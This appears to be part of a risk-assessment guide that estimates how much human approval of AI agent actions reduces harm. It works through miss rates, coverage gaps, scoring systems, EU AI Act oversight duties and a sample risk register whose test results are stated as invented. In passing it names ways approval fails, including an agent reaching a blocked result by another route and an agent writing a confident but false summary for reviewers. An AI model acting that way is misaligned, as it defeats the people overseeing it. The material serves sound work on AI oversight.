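Suppose an agent proposes to delete old accounts from a production database. The reviewer compares the command with a colleague's change request and a software-generated list of the accounts it would delete.

The basic miss rate, *N*, is 0.1, Swain and Guttmann's value for a routine check with written materials. Moderate dependence raises it to 0.229. The coverage figure of 0.9 is a judgement, set below 1 because there may be other routes to the database, such as a script with its own password. The credit is 0.9 × (1 − 0.229) = 0.69.

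The low estimate uses the handbook's upper limit of 0.5 for *N*, and the high estimate uses its value of 0.05 for a special one-off check, with low dependence. *N* affects the credit most. With the other inputs at their central values, raising *N* from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers the credit from 73 to 39 per cent.

Nobody has measured *N* for this kind of approval. The closest experimental figure is the 40 to 52 per cent catch rate across all violations with the consequence statement, after the correction for rarity. With coverage of 0.9, that gives a credit of only 36 to 47 per cent. Engineers who know their own database may do better than volunteers judging invented scenarios, but the 69 per cent figure is provisional until the company has tested its reviewers.

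### The same change without independent evidence

If the reviewer sees only the agent's summary, "remove inactive test accounts", the miss rate under high dependence rises to 0.55 and the credit falls to 41 per cent. If the reviewer shares the agent's false belief about the accounts, dependence is complete and the credit is zero.

The degree of dependence matters most here. A more careful reviewer barely helps, since halving *N* to 0.05 and raising coverage to 0.95 lifts the credit to just 45 per cent. The harm from real changes will have a mixture of causes. If a third of the expected harm came from beliefs that the agent and reviewer shared, and high dependence applied to the rest, the credit would be 27 per cent.

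Even that may be too high. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports a corrected catch rate of 14 to 22 per cent for people who saw only a short description, which gives a credit of 13 to 20 per cent at the same coverage. Those descriptions were accurate, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may write a false one. The paper warns that a confident but incorrect summary could cause automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, and recommends testing reviewers with deliberately wrong summaries. Until someone runs that test, 20 per cent is a safer starting point than 41.

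### A person behind an automated reviewer

The catch rate and its range come from the commands that the automated reviewer missed in Anthropic's experiment. The person removes about 5 per cent of the risk that the automated reviewer leaves, or 0.6 per cent of the risk before either check.

The conditional catch rate is the most important input. Using people's overall rate of 13.6 per cent instead would overstate the credit by a factor of 2.6.

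The estimate also holds only if a person sees every action that the automated reviewer allows. In Claude Code's auto mode, those actions run immediately, and people mainly make decisions after the reviewer has blocked something. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses this mode, only about 10 per cent of sessions included a block. In this mode, people see almost none of the actions that the reviewer wrongly allows, so an assessor shouldn't give a person any credit beyond that given to the automated reviewer.

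### When the credit approaches zero

The formula multiplies its terms, so one very low term makes the credit negligible. With coverage of 0.9, a catch rate of 0.77 and a stopping rate of 0.05, the credit would be 3 per cent.

| Condition | What it drives down |
|---|---|
| Users switch off prompts or permanently allow a whole class of commands | Coverage |
| The software runs an action if nobody answers in time | Coverage |
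| The harm comes from steps that never trigger a prompt | Coverage |
| Reviewers approve requests without reading them | Catch rate |
| The prompt leaves out the evidence of harm | Catch rate |
| The reviewer shares the agent's mistaken belief | Catch rate, through complete dependence |
| The agent reaches the same result by another route | Stopping rate |
| An automatic check in the alternative already blocks what the person would refuse | Credit over that alternative |
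| Approval encourages people to delegate much riskier work | Net credit |

Companies can prevent some of these failures through software design. AWS advises companies not to issue permanent permissions for every future use of an operation, because they remove human oversight from that whole class of operations. It recommends limiting each permission to a particular command, resource or set of parameters, and making riskier operations ineligible. It also recommends a time limit on every request, after which the software passes the request to another reviewer or, in most cases, blocks the action.

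### Why a good average may not be enough

A 90 per cent catch rate, with perfect coverage and a perfect stopping rate, reduces expected harm by a factor of ten. But if reviewers face 20 dangerous actions and judge each independently, they allow two on average, and the chance that they allow at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent.

If 1 request in 5,000 is dangerous, a team of 20 people who each answer 100 requests a day will see 20 dangerous requests in only about 50 working days.

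For file edits that users can undo, the average number of mistakes is the right measure, because two mistakes do about a tenth as much harm as twenty. For an action that could publish the whole customer database, the company needs to know the chance of even one mistake. Keeping that chance below 10 per cent over 20 independent actions requires a catch rate of about 99.5 per cent, far above any estimate in the table.

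The 88 per cent figure assumes that the decisions are independent. If reviewers instead allowed all 20 actions with a probability of 10 per cent and refused all 20 otherwise, the chance of at least one mistake would fall to 10 per cent. The expected number of mistakes would still be two, because any failure would let all 20 actions through. For harms a company couldn't survive, it should remove the agent's ability to perform the action, or add a barrier that doesn't depend on someone noticing the problem.

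### Discounts in risk scores

Some assessors already apply a standard discount for human involvement. Process-safety analysts allow a tenfold reduction in risk, or 90 per cent, for an operator's response to an alarm. That is larger than the high estimate for any of the five approval steps. Security scores include smaller discounts, but these don't measure a reduction in expected harm.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 gives a flaw a weight of 0.85 if an attacker can exploit it alone and 0.62 if another person must take some action, such as installing a program. The lower weight reduces the ease-of-attack part of the score by 27 per cent. The total falls by less because it also includes the damage. For example, a flaw that lets an attacker take complete control of a system over a network, without special access or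 difficulty, scores 9.8 if no user has to act and 8.8 if one does.

Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) explain where the weights 0.62 and 0.85 came from in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Experts labelled a set of real flaws by severity, and mathematicians then fitted an equation that placed the flaws in roughly the right score ranges. The specification gives no reason for the individual values. The ratio 0.62 ÷ 0.85 therefore should not be read as a 73 per cent chance that the user goes along with the attack. The 27 per cent credit that this reading implies equals the central estimate for the consumer assistant only by coincidence.

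Mell and colleagues also tested the equation against the judgements of 12 experts on 66 common types of flaw. On average, its scores were 0.13 points from the closest set of scores consistent with those judgements. This supports CVSS as a summary of expert opinion about severity, but nobody in that process counted how often users refuse to do what an attacker needs. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), also stresses that CVSS 3.1 measures severity and shouldn't be the only tool for assessing risk.

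OWASP, a community that publishes software security guidance, has a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 starts with a score from the newer CVSS 4.0 and adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities:

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten capability ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

One of the ten ratings is autonomy, which is 1 if the agent can act alone in critical systems and 0 if a human is always in the loop. In OWASP's example of an attacker misusing an agent's tools, the CVSS score is 9.4, the ratings add up to 9, the threat multiplier is 0.97 and the final score is 9.9. Requiring human approval for every action would lower the sum to 8, but the final score would still round to 9.9. In another example, where an employee corrupts an agent's stored information, the same change would lower the final score from 8.9 to 8.4.

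The autonomy rating resembles coverage because it depends on whether a person must approve an action, not on how often that person recognises danger. The rating is the same whether the person reviews each request carefully or approves every one unread.

The mitigation factor can make a much larger difference. It is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. If an assessor counted the approval step as a strong safeguard, the tool-misuse score would fall from 9.9 to 6.6, or from "critical" to "medium". OWASP reserves the 0.67 factor for safeguards that a company has validated and can enforce under real operating conditions. Routine command prompts with a credit of about 10 per cent don't qualify.

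OWASP describes the 33 per cent maximum reduction as a provisional value its designers agreed on, pending data. It also warns that equal differences in score don't correspond to equal differences in harm, so a score a third lower doesn't mean a third less harm. An assessor who has to report an AIVSS score should therefore record the credit separately.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias.

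These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a regulation adopted in July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments are now in force, and the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in the safety components of regulated products, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

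Many coding agents and personal assistants will fall outside both groups. Where Article 14 applies, it sets no minimum catch rate, so a company can't use compliance as evidence for a particular credit. A seeded test would be useful for both purposes because it could show whether reviewers still refuse dangerous actions after long experience with a reliable system.

### An entry for a risk register

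A risk register lists an organisation's risks and what it does about them. If an entry reads only "human approval required", the next assessor can't check the estimated risk reduction. The entry should record each input to the estimate, and the approval logs should support it. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the answer, the operation and the decision.

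The credit also needs an expiry date, because users' settings and the agent itself can change quickly. At the pace Anthropic reported in June 2026, the share of Claude Code users with a standing rule for shell commands would rise by about 26 percentage points in six months. A coverage figure measured at the start of that period could be far too high by the end.

The entry below is for the production database. Its test results are invented.

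| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | An agent deletes or overwrites customer records without authority |
| Approval step | An engineer must approve each destructive change before it runs |
| Alternative | The same agent and permissions, with no approval and no automated reviewer |
| Credit | 0.61 (range 0.35 to 0.78). Use 0.35 for decisions about irreversible loss |
| Coverage | 0.9. Of 200 destructive changes in the database's own log, 180 had a matching earlier approval. Assumes equal harm per change |
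| Catch rate | 0.75 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.87). Engineers refused 30 of 40 dangerous requests |
| Stopping rate | 0.9 (range 0.65 to 1). Judgement |
| Test evidence | Exercises in an isolated copy of the database, 2–27 November 2026. Engineers also refused 3 of 40 harmless requests |
| Known bias | Dangerous requests were more common in the exercises than in normal work, so the true catch rate is probably lower |
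| Conditions | The prompt includes a software-generated list of affected records. No standing permission covers deletion. The software blocks unanswered requests. No engineer reviews more than ten changes a day |
| Owner | Head of database operations |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or earlier if the agent's model, its permissions, the prompt or the review team changes. The credit is then zero until the company repeats the test |
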